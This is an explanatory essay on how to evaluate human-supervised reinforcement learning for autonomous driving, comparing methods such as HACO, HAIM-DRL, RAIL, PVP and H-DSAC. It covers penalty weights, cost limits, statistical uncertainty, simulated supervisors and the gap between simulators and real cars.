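The weight w is the return needed to offset one more violation. Reward shaping trains a policy on a sum of this kind. For example, the reward function used for the comparison methods in *From Learning to Mastery* adds 10 points for arriving and subtracts 5 for a collision. If the collision term has a weight of 1, one arrival offsets two collisions.

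The choice of w can decide the ranking. HACO's full method had 326 more points of return than the flat-penalty version and 0.37 more violations per episode. Dividing 326 by 0.37 gives about 880, so the flat-penalty version, whose car stays parked, ranks higher whenever w is above about 880. Anyone who would give up more than 880 metres of driving to prevent one collision should therefore prefer the parked car. That is far too much driving to give up to avoid hitting a traffic cone, but preventing a collision with a person is worth far more, so parking the car would be the right decision if the collisions were with people.

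A weighted sum can also hide a reasonable compromise. Consider three invented policies:

| Policy | Success rate | Violations per episode |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0 |
| B | 65% | 0.5 |
| C | 90% | 1.0 |

Neither A nor C beats B on both success rate and violations. But if the score is the success rate in percentage points minus w times the violations, B beats A only when w is below 30 and beats C only when w is above 50, so no value of w makes B the best of the three. Even so, someone who needs a success rate of at least 60% and wants as few violations as possible should choose B.

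Evaluators should fix the weight before they see the results. Otherwise they can choose the winner by choosing the weight.

### Setting a limit on violations

The designer can instead set a limit, d, on the average cost, which algorithms usually enforce through the adjustable price λ, known as a Lagrange multiplier:

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ[J_c(π) − d]

J_r is the policy's average return and J_c is its average cost. The algorithm changes the policy to make L larger and changes λ to make L smaller. Each round has three steps:

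1. The current policy drives a batch of episodes, and the algorithm calculates their average cost.
2. The algorithm updates the policy to increase reward minus λ times cost.
3. It updates the price: λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_c − d)), where η is a small step size.

Here is an invented example in which the limit is 1, η is 0.5 and λ starts at 0:

| Round | Average cost | Cost minus limit | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|
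| 1 | 3.0 | +2.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 2.2 | +1.2 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 1.4 | +0.4 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 0.8 | −0.2 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.7 |

In round 3, λ still rises even though the cost is falling quickly, because the cost remains above the limit. The policy then becomes more cautious than necessary, and λ starts to fall in round 4. Taking the maximum with zero prevents a negative λ, which would reward the car for crashing.

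If training converges, either the average cost equals the limit or λ is zero and the limit has no effect. In the example, where the final λ is 1.7, raising the limit from 1.0 to 1.1 would increase return by about 0.17 points.

Using this method means judging that violations below the limit do not matter. With a limit of 1, a policy that averages 0.99 collisions per drive ranks above one that never collides if the first has even a slightly higher return.

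Li and colleagues set a limit of 1 violation per episode for three methods. Only SAC-Lagrangian met it in the tests, with 0.72. PPO-Lagrangian had 1.18, and constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which restricts the size of each policy update to control violations, had 1.71. Training measures violations only in the training scenes, so the algorithms cannot enforce the limit on new roads.

Replacing a fixed penalty with a limit reduced PPO's violations from 3.41 to 1.18 per episode, but it also reduced the success rate from 69% to 51%. SAC's success rate fell from 82% to 73%, and its violations hardly changed.

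### Reporting the methods that no other method dominates

An evaluator can also avoid choosing a weight or a limit by reporting only the methods that no other method dominates. One method dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. Someone who cares only about those criteria has no reason to choose a dominated method.

HACO's table shows how much depends on the criteria. These are the figures for the three strongest methods:

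| Method | Return | Test violations | Success rate | Training violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, reward shaping | 386.77 ± 35.1 | 0.73 ± 1.18 | 0.82 ± 0.18 | 2,760 ± 950 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 351.96 ± 101.88 | 0.72 ± 0.49 | 0.73 ± 0.29 | 1,840 ± 490 |
| HACO | 349.25 ± 11.45 | 0.79 ± 0.31 | 0.83 ± 0.04 | 30 ± 11 |

SAC with reward shaping and SAC-Lagrangian both outperform HACO on both return and test violations. An evaluator who used only these two criteria would reject HACO.

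If success rate replaces return, HACO is no longer dominated, because its success rate of 0.83 is the highest of any trained method in the experiment. It is also not dominated if the evaluator keeps return and adds training violations as a measure, because it has about 30 violations and the two SAC methods have thousands.

Most of the differences in the test results are small compared with the spread between runs. HACO and SAC with reward shaping differ by 0.06 violations, while the standard deviations are 0.31 and 1.18. Their success rates differ by one percentage point. Only the difference in training violations is far larger than the spread.

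Adding criteria also means that some poor methods are no longer dominated. Behavioural cloning learns from recorded drives, so it has no collisions of its own during training. Once training violations count, no method dominates it, despite its success rate of 1%. The stationary version of HACO had 0.42 test violations, fewer than any other trained policy, so no other trained policy would dominate it in a comparison that includes test violations. The evaluator can exclude such policies by requiring a minimum success rate, but setting that minimum is a value judgement, as is choosing the criteria.

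### HAIM-DRL and the traffic behind the car

Success and collision rates describe only the car itself. A car that often brakes hard for no reason may arrive safely every time and still cause trouble for the drivers behind it. Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2024), in *HAIM-DRL*, address this by adding a term for traffic disturbance to HACO's objective. (The same research group developed PE-RLHF.) The policy maximises

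ψQ + αH − βQ_takeover − φQ_disturbance

The first three terms come from HACO, where Q_takeover was called Q_int. Q_disturbance is the expected future disturbance to traffic. The terms are weighted and summed, and the researchers recommend raising ψ where safety matters most and φ where traffic flow matters most.

To calculate the disturbance, the program imagines that the car continues its current action for a short time. It predicts how the following vehicles would respond, using the intelligent driver model, a standard formula for how drivers adjust their speed to the vehicle in front. The cost is

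C = 1 − exp(−Δv)

where Δv is the change in the followers' average speed. The printed formula subtracts the current speed from the predicted speed, so a slowdown would produce a negative cost and reward the car for causing it. The researchers describe a cost that grows with the deviation in speed, which suggests that Δv should be the size of the change. A slowdown of 2 metres per second then costs 0.86. The cost applies only when the car's acceleration crosses a threshold, so that ordinary small adjustments go unpunished.

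For evaluation, Huang and colleagues report the disturbance rate, the share of time steps at which the car's acceleration exceeds the threshold. Despite its name, this rate doesn't measure the effect on other vehicles, so a car parked in the middle of a lane has a disturbance rate of zero even while it blocks traffic. Among their trained policies, the one from GAIL, an imitation method, had the lowest disturbance rate (0.001) but a success rate of 3%. The researchers attribute the low disturbance rate to the car hardly moving.

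The best evidence for HAIM-DRL's extra term comes from comparing versions with and without it. The disturbance rate was 0.023 with the term and 0.035 without it, while the success rate was 85% in both cases and violations were almost equal, at 0.76 and 0.77 per episode. The term seems to have made driving smoother here without reducing success or increasing violations, although the version without it was run only once.

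The size of the improvement over HACO is less clear. HACO's disturbance rate was 0.038. The main results table gives 0.0023 for HAIM-DRL, a reduction of 94%, but the table of ablations (tests that remove one component at a time) gives 0.023, a reduction of about 40%. The text gives a rate of around 0.02, which supports the smaller reduction.

Hard braking is sometimes the only way to avoid a collision, so metrics should not penalise every instance of it. An evaluator can replay each instance in the simulator with gentler braking. If the car then crashes, the hard braking should not count against it.

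### RAIL and the price of caution

RAIL, a method from January 2026, shows how a safety mechanism can make a car too cautious. *Risk-Aware Human-in-the-Loop Framework with Adaptive Intrusion Response for Autonomous Vehicles* describes a safety layer between the policy and the car. At each step, it calculates three warning signals between 0 and 1:

- r₁ compares the curve the car is following with the curve it planned to follow.
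- r₂ rises as the time to collision gets shorter.
- r₃ measures how unusual the laser scanner's readings are, which could mean that someone is feeding it false data.

The layer combines them into a risk score:

risk = 1 − (1 − 0.3r₁)(1 − 0.4r₂)(1 − 0.3r₃)

If the car is approaching a stopped van too quickly, the signals might be 0.1, 0.8 and 0. The risk is then 1 − 0.97 × 0.68 × 1, or 0.34. This is above the threshold of 0.3, so the layer chooses a "shield", such as extra braking, a speed cap or a limit on steering. It blends the shield's action with the policy's:

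executed action = (1 − α) · a_policy + α · a_shield

The shield's share, α, grows with the risk. A person can still override both the shield and the policy. RAIL learns which shield to use based on whether a takeover follows, and it subtracts a small penalty that depends on how much the shield changed the policy's action.

The main test used MetaDrive:

| Method | Return | Success rate | Test violations | Disturbance rate | Training violations |
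|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, reward shaping | 384.6 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.015 | 2,780 |
| HACO | 350.0 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.038 | 30.1 |
| HAIM-DRL | 354.3 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.0023 | 29.8 |
| RAIL | 360.7 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.0027 | 29.1 |

On these averages, RAIL dominates HACO. It does not dominate SAC, which has a higher return, or HAIM-DRL, which has a lower disturbance rate if 0.0023 is correct. RAIL's lead over HAIM-DRL in violations is only 0.01. The figures for the older methods are identical to those Huang and colleagues published, so these methods were probably not rerun alongside RAIL.

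The study's definitions also make its violation figure hard to interpret. Success means arriving without colliding or leaving the road, and a collision ends the episode, so a success rate of 85% allows at most 0.15 collisions per episode. The other 0.60 violations would have to be lane departures, which the study also counts, unless the published figures follow a different definition.

In the CARLA simulator, RAIL had the highest success rate but not the fewest violations. It reached the destination in 41% of episodes with 12.38 violations per episode, compared with 38% and 11.25 for HAIM-DRL. RAIL's advantage was clearer when the researchers simulated attacks on the car. With false steering and acceleration commands, its success rate was 68%, compared with 62% for HAIM-DRL. People had to take over in 37% of the attacked episodes with RAIL and 74% with HAIM-DRL.

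The researchers then removed or simplified parts of RAIL:

| Version | Success rate | Test violations | Disturbance rate | Average speed (km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full RAIL | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.0027 | 22.8 |
| No penalty for using the shields | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.0044 | 16.6 |
| No time-to-collision signal | 0.67 | 1.02 | 0.0220 | 22.5 |
| No path signal | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.0140 | 22.7 |
| No laser-scanner signal | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.0049 | 23.3 |
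| Equal weights for the signals | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.0056 | 20.4 |
| Fixed choice of shield | 0.79 | 1.10 | 0.0180 | 19.7 |

Without the penalty, the safety layer used its shields too much. In 100 drives, this version would have three fewer violations than full RAIL but 11 fewer arrivals. An evaluator would prefer it only if they considered avoiding one violation worth nearly four arrivals. The reward function in *From Learning to Mastery* implies the opposite priority, since it gives one arrival the same weight as two collisions.

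The lower speed may explain many of the failures. An episode lasts at most 1,000 steps, or 100 seconds. In that time a car covers 461 metres at 16.6 km/h and 633 metres at 22.8 km/h, so some of the slower cars may have run out of time. If so, a longer limit would raise the success rate without any change in the policy. Evaluators should report timeouts separately from crashes.

Changing the weights from 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 to one third each may have made the car drive more slowly because it lets the path signal or the laser-scanner signal activate a shield alone. With the original weights, either signal alone can raise the risk only to 0.30, which is not above the threshold. With equal weights, either can raise it to 0.33, which is. The slower driving could also be chance, since the ablation results include no measure of spread.

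### Can safety and performance improve together?

The results for different methods suggest that they can. In *From Learning to Mastery*, methods with fewer violations also tended to arrive more often:

| Method | Test violations | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3.92 | 0.44 |
| SAC | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| PVP | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| DSAC | 0.47 | 0.77 |
| H-DSAC | 0.31 | 0.83 |

H-DSAC adds human supervision to DSAC, a version of SAC that estimates the range of possible returns. Safety and driving performance can improve together because many driving errors harm both. A car that misjudges a bend may hit something and fail to arrive. Removing RAIL's time-to-collision signal made both safety and performance worse.

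Part of this pattern can come from how the measures are defined. If a collision ends the episode, every collision also counts as a failure to arrive, so the two measures are necessarily related to some extent. The evidence is stronger when the car can continue after a collision, as in MetaDrive's safety tasks.

The evidence also points more towards a trade-off between safety and performance when a particular method is made more cautious, an effect that comparisons between methods do not show. PPO's success rate fell by 18 percentage points when a cost limit replaced its fixed penalty, and RAIL's fell by 11 when it could use its shields without penalty. It seems likely that better learning improves both safety and performance while a policy still makes many basic mistakes, and that extra caution reduces performance once those mistakes are gone. HAIM-DRL's disturbance term is a partial exception,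 but it targets smoothness rather than collisions.

A direct test would be to train each method several times with different cost limits, such as 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2 violations per episode, and plot success rate against violations in new scenes. HACO has no cost limit, but the test could vary the weight of its intervention penalty instead. If one method has a higher success rate at every level of violations, it offers a better trade-off. If the curves coincide, the methods differ only in how cautious their settings are. The published comparison has only one setting for each method, so it cannot show whether SAC-Lagrangian with a stricter limit would have matched HACO's success rate with fewer violations.

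## When is a difference between two methods real?

Li and colleagues reported that HACO's policy reached its destination in 83% of test episodes. When Peng and colleagues trained HACO themselves to compare it with PVP, it succeeded in 14%. RAIL's results table, published later, again lists 83% for HACO. PVP succeeded in 86% of episodes, so it leads HACO by 72 or 3 percentage points, depending on the HACO figure used.

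### Why did HACO's success rate drop from 83% to 14%?

Here are HACO's results in MetaDrive from five experiments:

| Experiment | Training steps | Success rate | Training violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| HACO's own, steering wheel | 30,000 | 83% ± 4 | 30.14 ± 11.36 |
| HAIM-DRL, steering wheel | 30,000 | 83% ± 7 | 30.05 ± 10.89 |
| PE-RLHF | 30,000 | 82% ± 6 | 36.59 ± 11.64 |
| RAIL | 30,000 | 83% ± 7 | 30.05 ± 10.89 |
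| PVP, steering wheel | 40,000 | 36% | 42 |
| PVP, keyboard | 40,000 | 14% | 130 |
| PVP, gamepad | 40,000 | 0% | 55 |

RAIL's row is almost certainly copied from HAIM-DRL's. The two rows have identical decimals, which a new run would be very unlikely to produce, since *Risk-Aware Human-in-the-Loop Framework with Adaptive Intrusion Response for Autonomous Vehicles* describes a car with 72 laser beams and the car in the HAIM-DRL experiment had 240 distance readings. HAIM-DRL's figures, however, differ from Li's, and Huang and colleagues describe three HACO runs of their own. With the PE-RLHF experiment, there are three apparently separate results near 83%, from two research groups.

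The control device may explain only part of the low results. Peng and colleagues noticed that people with a gamepad tend to push the stick to its limits, and HACO has no mechanism to stop these extreme actions from distorting its value estimates. But even with a steering wheel, HACO reached only 36% in their experiment. If that run is typical, the device accounts for 22 of the 69 points between 14% and 83%, and something else accounts for the other 47.

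Several other explanations are unlikely, given what the papers report. Peng and colleagues trained HACO for longer than Li's team did, and they reported the best version of each policy, which should have raised the figure. Their supervisors could train a good policy, because PVP reached 81% with the same kind of wheel. The team also knew the method well, since all three of HACO's developers worked on PVP.

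Bad luck is harder to rule out. Peng and colleagues give standard deviations only for repeated experiments, and they give none for HACO, so each of their HACO figures probably comes from one run. Li's three runs varied by only 4 points, but if HACO failed completely in one run out of five, three runs would still all succeed about half the time. At that failure rate, though, the chance of three failures in a row, one with each device, would be under 1%.

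Two explanations remain, and the first is that the implementations differed. Peng and colleagues used three times Li's learning rate and 128 examples per update instead of 1,024. They also lowered a setting from 10 to 1 in the term that ranks the person's actions above the policy's. Most of their code used a different software library, while the HAIM-DRL experiment, which did reproduce the 83%, used the same library as Li's.

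The second possible explanation is how people took over. Li's supervisors stepped in when danger was imminent. Peng's could also step in whenever the car did something they would not have done. Using the steering wheel, they controlled 53% of HACO's steps, compared with 28% in the original experiment. Li and colleagues found that HACO's success rate fell to 40% when takeovers were rare and long, which is close to the 36% here. A count of separate takeovers would help to test this explanation. A better test would be to have the same people supervise HACO under every combination of the two teams' instructions and settings.

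PVP's success rate has been more consistent, at 86% in the original experiment and 80% in *From Learning to Mastery*. Its training violations differed more, with 77 in the original and 34 in *From Learning to Mastery*. That count depends heavily on how violations are defined. Peng and colleagues include contact with the pavement and add 1 for every time step that a collision lasts.

### Few runs, and a choice of checkpoints

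A supervised run takes about an hour of a person's time, so researchers do few of them. They also have to decide which checkpoint (a version of the policy saved during training) to report.

| Experiment | Runs of the main method | Supervisors | Version reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| HACO | 3 | One person per experiment | Tested after every training iteration, with no stated rule for choosing |
| PVP | Several, number not stated | Five people, random order | Best checkpoint |
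| HAIM-DRL | 3, although another passage gives 5 | One person | Average of the maximum values at the last checkpoint |
| RAIL | 5 | Not stated | Best checkpoint on a separate validation set |

HAIM-DRL's rule for choosing which results to report is unclear. If it reports the maximum of each measure separately, the return and success rate may come from different tests.

Reporting only the best checkpoint inflates results. Suppose a policy has stopped improving and truly succeeds in 80% of episodes. If a researcher tests 20 checkpoints on 50 new episodes each, the best will score about 90% on average, by luck alone. With only five checkpoints, the best will score about 86%. A method can therefore gain about 4 points over an identical competitor just because its developers tested more checkpoints.

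RAIL's validation set avoids this problem if the final test uses other scenes. Fixing the number of training steps in advance and reporting the last checkpoint also works, although it can disadvantage a method whose performance fluctuates.

The supervisor also changes between runs. *User Simulation in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) names fatigue and learning effects as reasons user studies are hard to reproduce. Li and Peng both gave participants at least three hours of rest between experiments, which helps with fatigue but does not undo learning. If a supervisor's policies succeeded 3 percentage points more often with each successive run, whichever method they used, three runs of method A followed by three of method B would give B a 9-point lead in average success rate, even if the methods were equally good.

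The PVP study used practice sessions and a random order, the best protection against learning effects in any of the four experiments. But with only five people, random orders can still be unbalanced. If each person tries two methods in a random order, there is a 38% chance that at least four of the five will start with the same one.

### Does RAIL have fewer training violations than HAIM-DRL?

RAIL's results table lists 29.07 ± 11.36 training violations for RAIL and 29.84 ± 10.25 for HAIM-DRL, so RAIL had 0.77 fewer. These results are over five runs, each with a different seed (the number that starts a program's random number generator).

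The uncertainty of an average is smaller than the standard deviation of the individual runs, because high and low runs partly cancel. For a difference between two averages, it is

standard error = √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂) = √(11.36²/5 + 10.25²/5) ≈ 6.8

Here s is a standard deviation and n is a number of runs. The difference of 0.77 is about a ninth of its standard error. If the two methods were equally safe, a difference at least this large would appear about 91% of the time.

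A confidence interval is more informative. With five runs per method, the 95% interval for the difference extends 2.3 standard errors in each direction, from about 15 more violations with RAIL to about 17 fewer. Because it includes zero, the data do not show which method is safer. They also do not show that the methods are equally safe, because the interval includes a difference of 15 violations, which would be half the total.

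The real uncertainty is probably larger. HAIM-DRL's figures in this table match those in its own paper, which describes three runs. With three runs instead of five, the standard error is 7.8 and the interval extends about 20 violations in each direction. RAIL's standard deviation of 11.36 is also identical to the one Li and colleagues reported for HACO. That may be a coincidence, but it would be worth checking against the individual runs.

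Researchers would need about 3,100 runs of each method to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.77 violations. With five runs each, they could reliably detect only a difference of about 22 violations or more, so the better method would have to prevent nearly three quarters of the violations that occur under the other.

Some published differences are far larger than that. SAC with reward shaping had 2,760 ± 950 training violations over five runs, and HACO had 30 ± 11 over three. The difference is 2,730, with a standard error of 425 and an interval from about 1,550 to 3,900. A few runs are enough to support the claim that supervision prevented most of the violations, but not to rank the supervised methods against each other.

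### Would the result hold for other supervisors?

A new seed changes the policy's starting point and the traffic it meets, but the person at the wheel stays the same. If that person happens to suit one method, that method will have the advantage in every additional run.

Suppose that P people each supervise R runs with each of two methods. The uncertainty of the difference between the methods is then

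standard error = √[ τ²/P + 2σ²/(P·R) ]

σ is the variation between runs by the same person with the same method. τ is how much the true difference between the methods varies from person to person. If both are 10 violations, the formula gives:

| Supervisors | Runs per person with each method | Total runs of each method | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 11.8 |
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 10.2 |
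| 5 | 1 | 5 | 7.7 |
| 10 | 5 | 50 | 3.7 |

Five supervisors with one run each give more information than one supervisor with 50 runs. An experiment with a single supervisor also provides no information about τ, so its researchers would calculate the standard error from the second term alone, get 2.0 for 50 runs, and mistakenly believe their result was very precise.

The PE-RLHF experiment suggests that τ can be large. With the experienced supervisor, HACO had 20 more training violations than PE-RLHF, and with the amateur it had 130 more. These were single runs, but a comparison using only the experienced supervisor would have missed most of the possible benefit.

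Huang and colleagues defend the use of one expert in the HAIM-DRL experiment by comparing supervisors to driving instructors, whose styles differ although their students all learn to drive safely. They argue that a supervisor's personal preferences do not endanger training as long as the supervisor rarely makes or allows an unsafe move. This is a reasonable argument about keeping training safe, but it does not show that two methods will rank the same way with every supervisor. The researchers suggest learning from a variety of drivers in future work.

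### Programs that stand in for the supervisor

Many researchers use a simulated supervisor because people's time is expensive. The simulated supervisor needs a rule for when to take over and a policy that supplies the corrective actions. *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that tests with simulated users are quick and repeatable, and that the researcher can set how accurate, available and knowledgeable the adviser is. The paper calls such evaluations "indicative".

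*Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (2025) used a driving policy trained with PPO as the supervisor in MetaDrive. This policy reached its destination in about 80% of episodes and crashed in about 10%. The researchers could test the learning policy on 100 episodes every 200 steps, and compare a new method with HACO and PVP under the same supervisor. The new method completed the task more often than HACO and needed less intervention than PVP. These results may not hold with human supervisors, who can tire or change their habits.

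The rules for taking over vary:

| Rule | When the program takes over |
|---|---|
| Random | At random moments, at a fixed rate |
| Unlikely action | When an expert policy would rarely choose the proposed action |
| Action suboptimality | When the proposed action's value is too far below that of the best action |
| Probit | With a probability that depends on the action the person would prefer and the one they expect from the robot |
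| Accumulated error | When the errors over a recent period add up to more than a threshold |
| Progress | Usually when the robot has made too little progress over the last k steps |

The progress rule comes from Teegavarapu and colleagues, who had found that people tend to take over when a robot stops getting closer to its goal. The probability of a takeover at time t is

α if V\*(s_t) − V\*(s_{t−k}) < δ, and β otherwise

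V\* is the reference policy's value estimate, as before. Suppose k is 10, δ is 0.02, α is 30% and β is 1%. If the value was 0.50 ten steps ago and is 0.51 now, the robot has gained only 0.01, and the program takes over with a probability of 30%. If the value has risen to 0.60, the probability is 1%.

The researchers chose k and δ by trying many combinations on records of human takeovers, with one setting for all tasks and participants. They then compared three rules on records they had held back:

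| Rule | Predicted takeovers that matched a human one (precision) | Human takeovers predicted (recall) |
|---|---|---|
| Random, at the human rate | 8% | 8% |
| Action suboptimality | 11% | 45% |
| Progress | 18% | 61% |

The progress rule was the best of the three, but more than four fifths of its predicted takeovers were still wrong. Teegavarapu and colleagues describe the data they used to choose the settings as held back too. If they also used those data for testing, the 18% and 61% somewhat overstate performance.

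### Does a simulated supervisor rank methods as people do?

A simulated supervisor that mistimes individual takeovers can still be useful if the same methods perform best under it as under human supervisors. To test this, Teegavarapu and colleagues had four people supervise six learning methods on two simulated robot tasks, in 48 runs. They ranked the methods by final success rate, then repeated the comparison with the three rules in place of the people. To make the corrective actions in the rule-based runs imperfect, like people's, they used a partly trained policy that succeeded about 50% to 70% of the time.

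Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

Here n is the number of methods and d is the difference between a method's two ranks. The correlation ranges from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. The progress rule reproduced the human ranking exactly, so its correlation was 1.0. The random and action-suboptimality rules matched the human ranking less closely. HIL-SERL did better with the random rule than with the action-suboptimality rule, which favoured HG-DAgger. A researcher's conclusions about the same methods could therefore depend on the choice of simulated supervisor.

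The perfect score is encouraging but weaker evidence than it looks, because part of the ranking may be easy to predict. HIL-SERL and RLIF failed to learn within the available steps when people supervised them, so almost any rule might put them at the bottom. Suppose that all reasonable rules give the same top two, middle two and bottom two methods. Only eight orders are then possible, so a rule has a one in eight chance of matching people's ranking by luck, compared with one in 720 if it ordered all six methods at random. If researchers try three such rules independently, the chance that at least one matches is 33%.

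The human ranking is also uncertain, because it comes from only four people, who each supervised each method once per task. If another four people reversed the order of two neighbouring methods, the correlation would fall to 0.94. Three of the six methods are also closely related: Q-OIL, Q-OIL without its imitation term, and the method Q-OIL reduces to when its bonus is zero. A stronger test would use more methods, new people and new tasks, including driving.

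The quality of the corrections also affects the comparison. When Teegavarapu and colleagues used simulated supervisors that always succeeded, HG-DAgger was competitive with Q-OIL, but Q-OIL was ahead when the supervisors were less skilled. Imitation copies the supervisor's mistakes, so it looks much better when there are none, and a test with a perfect supervisor would favour it unfairly.

*A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) cites studies in which results with simulated advisers differed from results with people, but it still describes simulated advisers as useful early in a project. They suit work that would need hundreds of runs, such as finding good settings or checking how much a two-second delay matters. *User Simulation in the Era of Generative AI* describes evaluation with a collection of simulated users. A ranking of methods that holds when simulated users follow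 several different rules deserves more confidence than one that depends on a single rule. The final comparison still needs people, who are also the only source of evidence about workload.

### How to design a fair comparison

The HACO case suggests that researchers should first use a few runs to reproduce the older method's published result before comparing anything with it. If HACO with a steering wheel succeeds in 36% of episodes instead of 83%, they should find out why before reporting that another method is better. They should also spend as much effort tuning the older method as their own.

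The supervisors should resemble the people who will do the job, and each of them should supervise every method. With two methods, half the people start with A and half with B. With four methods, four orders are enough:

- A, B, D, C
- B, C, A, D
- C, D, B, A
- D, A, C, B

Each method appears once in every position and follows each of the others once. Practice and tiredness therefore affect all four about equally, provided the same number of people follow each order.

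Supervisors should not know which method they are training, because someone who expects the new method to be better may give it more attention. Hiding the method's name may not be enough. For instance, Peng's participants might have recognised HACO by its jittery driving. To check, researchers can ask supervisors afterwards to guess which method was which, and report how often they were right.

The analysis should treat the supervisor as a random effect, which means regarding the participants as a sample from a larger group. A suitable model is

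result = average + method + supervisor + supervisor-with-method + order + noise

The supervisor term accounts for people who do well with every method. The supervisor-with-method term accounts for people who do especially well with one particular method, and its spread is related to τ in the earlier formula. That spread can be estimated separately from noise only if some people supervise the same method more than once.

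When each person does one run with each of two methods, researchers can use a simpler analysis: they subtract each person's result with B from their result with A and analyse the differences. Suppose that eight supervisors had 12, 3, −4, 9, 15, 1, 7 and 5 more training violations with A than with B. The average difference is 6.0, the standard deviation is 6.1, and the standard error is 6.1/√8, or 2.2. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.9 to 11.1. Method B probably causes fewer violations for people like these, but the average benefit could be as small as about one violation per run or as large as eleven. The researchers should publish all eight differences, because the average doesn't show that one person had fewer violations with A.

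Researchers should choose the main measure, the number of training steps and the rule for picking a checkpoint before the first run. Driving experiments often report five or more measures. If two methods are equally good and five measures are independent, the new method has a 97% chance of coming out ahead on at least one of them.

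## What does a simulator result say about a car on the road?

During training, HACO's car collided about once every 100 seconds, which was tolerable only because the car was simulated. *Dynamics-Decoupled Trajectory Alignment for Sim-to-Real Transfer in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) notes that most research on reinforcement learning for driving uses only simulation or recorded data. How much we can learn about real cars from simulator results depends on what the simulator leaves out.

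### What the simulator leaves out

In MetaDrive, a policy receives exact distances to the objects around it. A real car has to estimate them from sensors that miss some objects and misplace others. *Sim2Real-AD* (Huang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) measured how this affects driving in the CARLA simulator. A policy trained on a perfect overhead map of its surroundings succeeded in 57% of test drives with that map, and in 20% with a map reconstructed from a single front camera.

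With both perfect and imperfect sensing, 20% of drives had a collision, but the average drive fell from 187 metres to 84 with imperfect sensing, so collisions per kilometre more than doubled. Perfect sensing therefore inflates the success rate, and collisions per drive can stay the same even when collisions per kilometre rise. The collision figures are rough because the test used only ten routes. After the researchers retrained the policy on camera maps and gave it a control system suited to a real vehicle, it succeeded in 27% of simulated drives. It then drove a full-size Ford van through car-following, obstacle-avoidance and stop-sign tests without any training on real roads.

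**Vehicle dynamics.** A real car responds to the same command differently from a simulated one because of its tyres, its wheelbase and the delay before its brakes respond. If the simulator omits a braking delay of 0.2 seconds, it understates the stopping distance at 50 km/h by 2.8 metres. A car that stops two metres short of an obstacle in that simulator would hit it on the road, so the simulator understates collisions. In *What Matters for Simulation to Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (2026), a race car trained in simulation overshot its goal because the simulator modelled skidding poorly. After 20 trials with the real car, it reached the goal faster and more precisely.

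**Other road users.** Simulated drivers often follow a fixed rule, such as the intelligent driver model, which responds only to the vehicle ahead. This can make a driving program's score too high or too low. According to *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026), Hagedorn and colleagues (2025) found that rule-based traffic makes driving programs look better than they do among more realistic road users. It also changes their ranking, so the best method in one kind of simulated traffic may not be the best in another. *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) also replaced rule-based traffic with more realistic road users, and some programs' scores fell while others rose.

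A person who supervises a simulated car from a desk cannot get hurt. In a real car, the same person would probably take over earlier, so a simulator is likely to understate the takeover rate and overstate training violations. With earlier takeovers, the training data would also include fewer situations that follow a mistake. Researchers could test this directly by having the same people supervise the same policy in a simulator and on a closed track.

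Delay can also affect the link between the supervisor and the car. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Human Driving*, used human corrections to improve driving programs in CARLA. They did not test their method in real traffic, and they name communication delay, sensor noise and unpredictable road users as obstacles to using it there.

### H-DSAC: from MetaDrive to a university campus

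H-DSAC, which combines PVP's way of learning from takeovers with DSAC, avoids most of these gaps by training on the road itself.

The researchers behind *From Learning to Mastery* first tested it in MetaDrive, with 20 training scenes and 10 test scenes:

| Method | Training steps | Steps driven by a person | Training violations | Test return | Test violations per episode | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
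| PPO | 1,000,000 | None | 45,120 | 279 | 3.92 | 44% |
| SAC | 1,000,000 | None | 7,940 | 350 | 1.00 | 73% |
| DSAC | 1,000,000 | None | 7,440 | 349 | 0.47 | 77% |
| HG-DAgger | 50,000 | 34,900 | 56 | 142 | 2.10 | 30% |
| IWR | 50,000 | 37,100 | 49 | 330 | 4.00 | 70% |
| PVP | 50,000 | 15,700 | 34 | 338 | 0.65 | 80% |
| H-DSAC | 50,000 | 14,800 | 32 | 353 | 0.31 | 83% |

H-DSAC's success rate is three percentage points higher than PVP's, but that difference is within the variation between runs. It is clearer that H-DSAC has fewer test violations. With three runs of each method, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 0.06 to 0.62 fewer violations per episode.

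The researchers then trained a new policy from scratch on a real vehicle at Tianjin University, on campus roads with pedestrians, bicycles and other traffic. A laser scanner detected obstacles, and a program converted them into 240 distance readings like those in MetaDrive. Any obstacle that went undetected would be missing from these readings. The human operator could take over with a button, the steering wheel or the pedals.

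Training lasted 100,000 steps at 10 steps per second, or about 2 hours 47 minutes, although the researchers report approximately two hours. The difference matters because two hours at that rate would be only 72,000 steps, and the policy did not become stable until about 80,000.

| Step | Time at 10 steps per second | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10,000 | 0–17 minutes | The car drove almost at random and the operator took over often |
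| 10,000–40,000 | 17–67 minutes | Takeovers fell, and the car drove straight but at an uneven speed |
| About 50,000 | 83 minutes | The researchers introduced harder scenes with pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles, and takeovers jumped |
| 60,000 | 100 minutes | Takeovers had fallen again |
| 80,000 | 133 minutes | The car completed the route without help |

The jump at 50,000 steps is an example of a takeover rate rising because the scenes got harder. The later fall is better evidence of learning than the earlier one because it happened in harder traffic, and the unassisted drive is stronger evidence still. But the car had practised on the same route for more than two hours before that drive.

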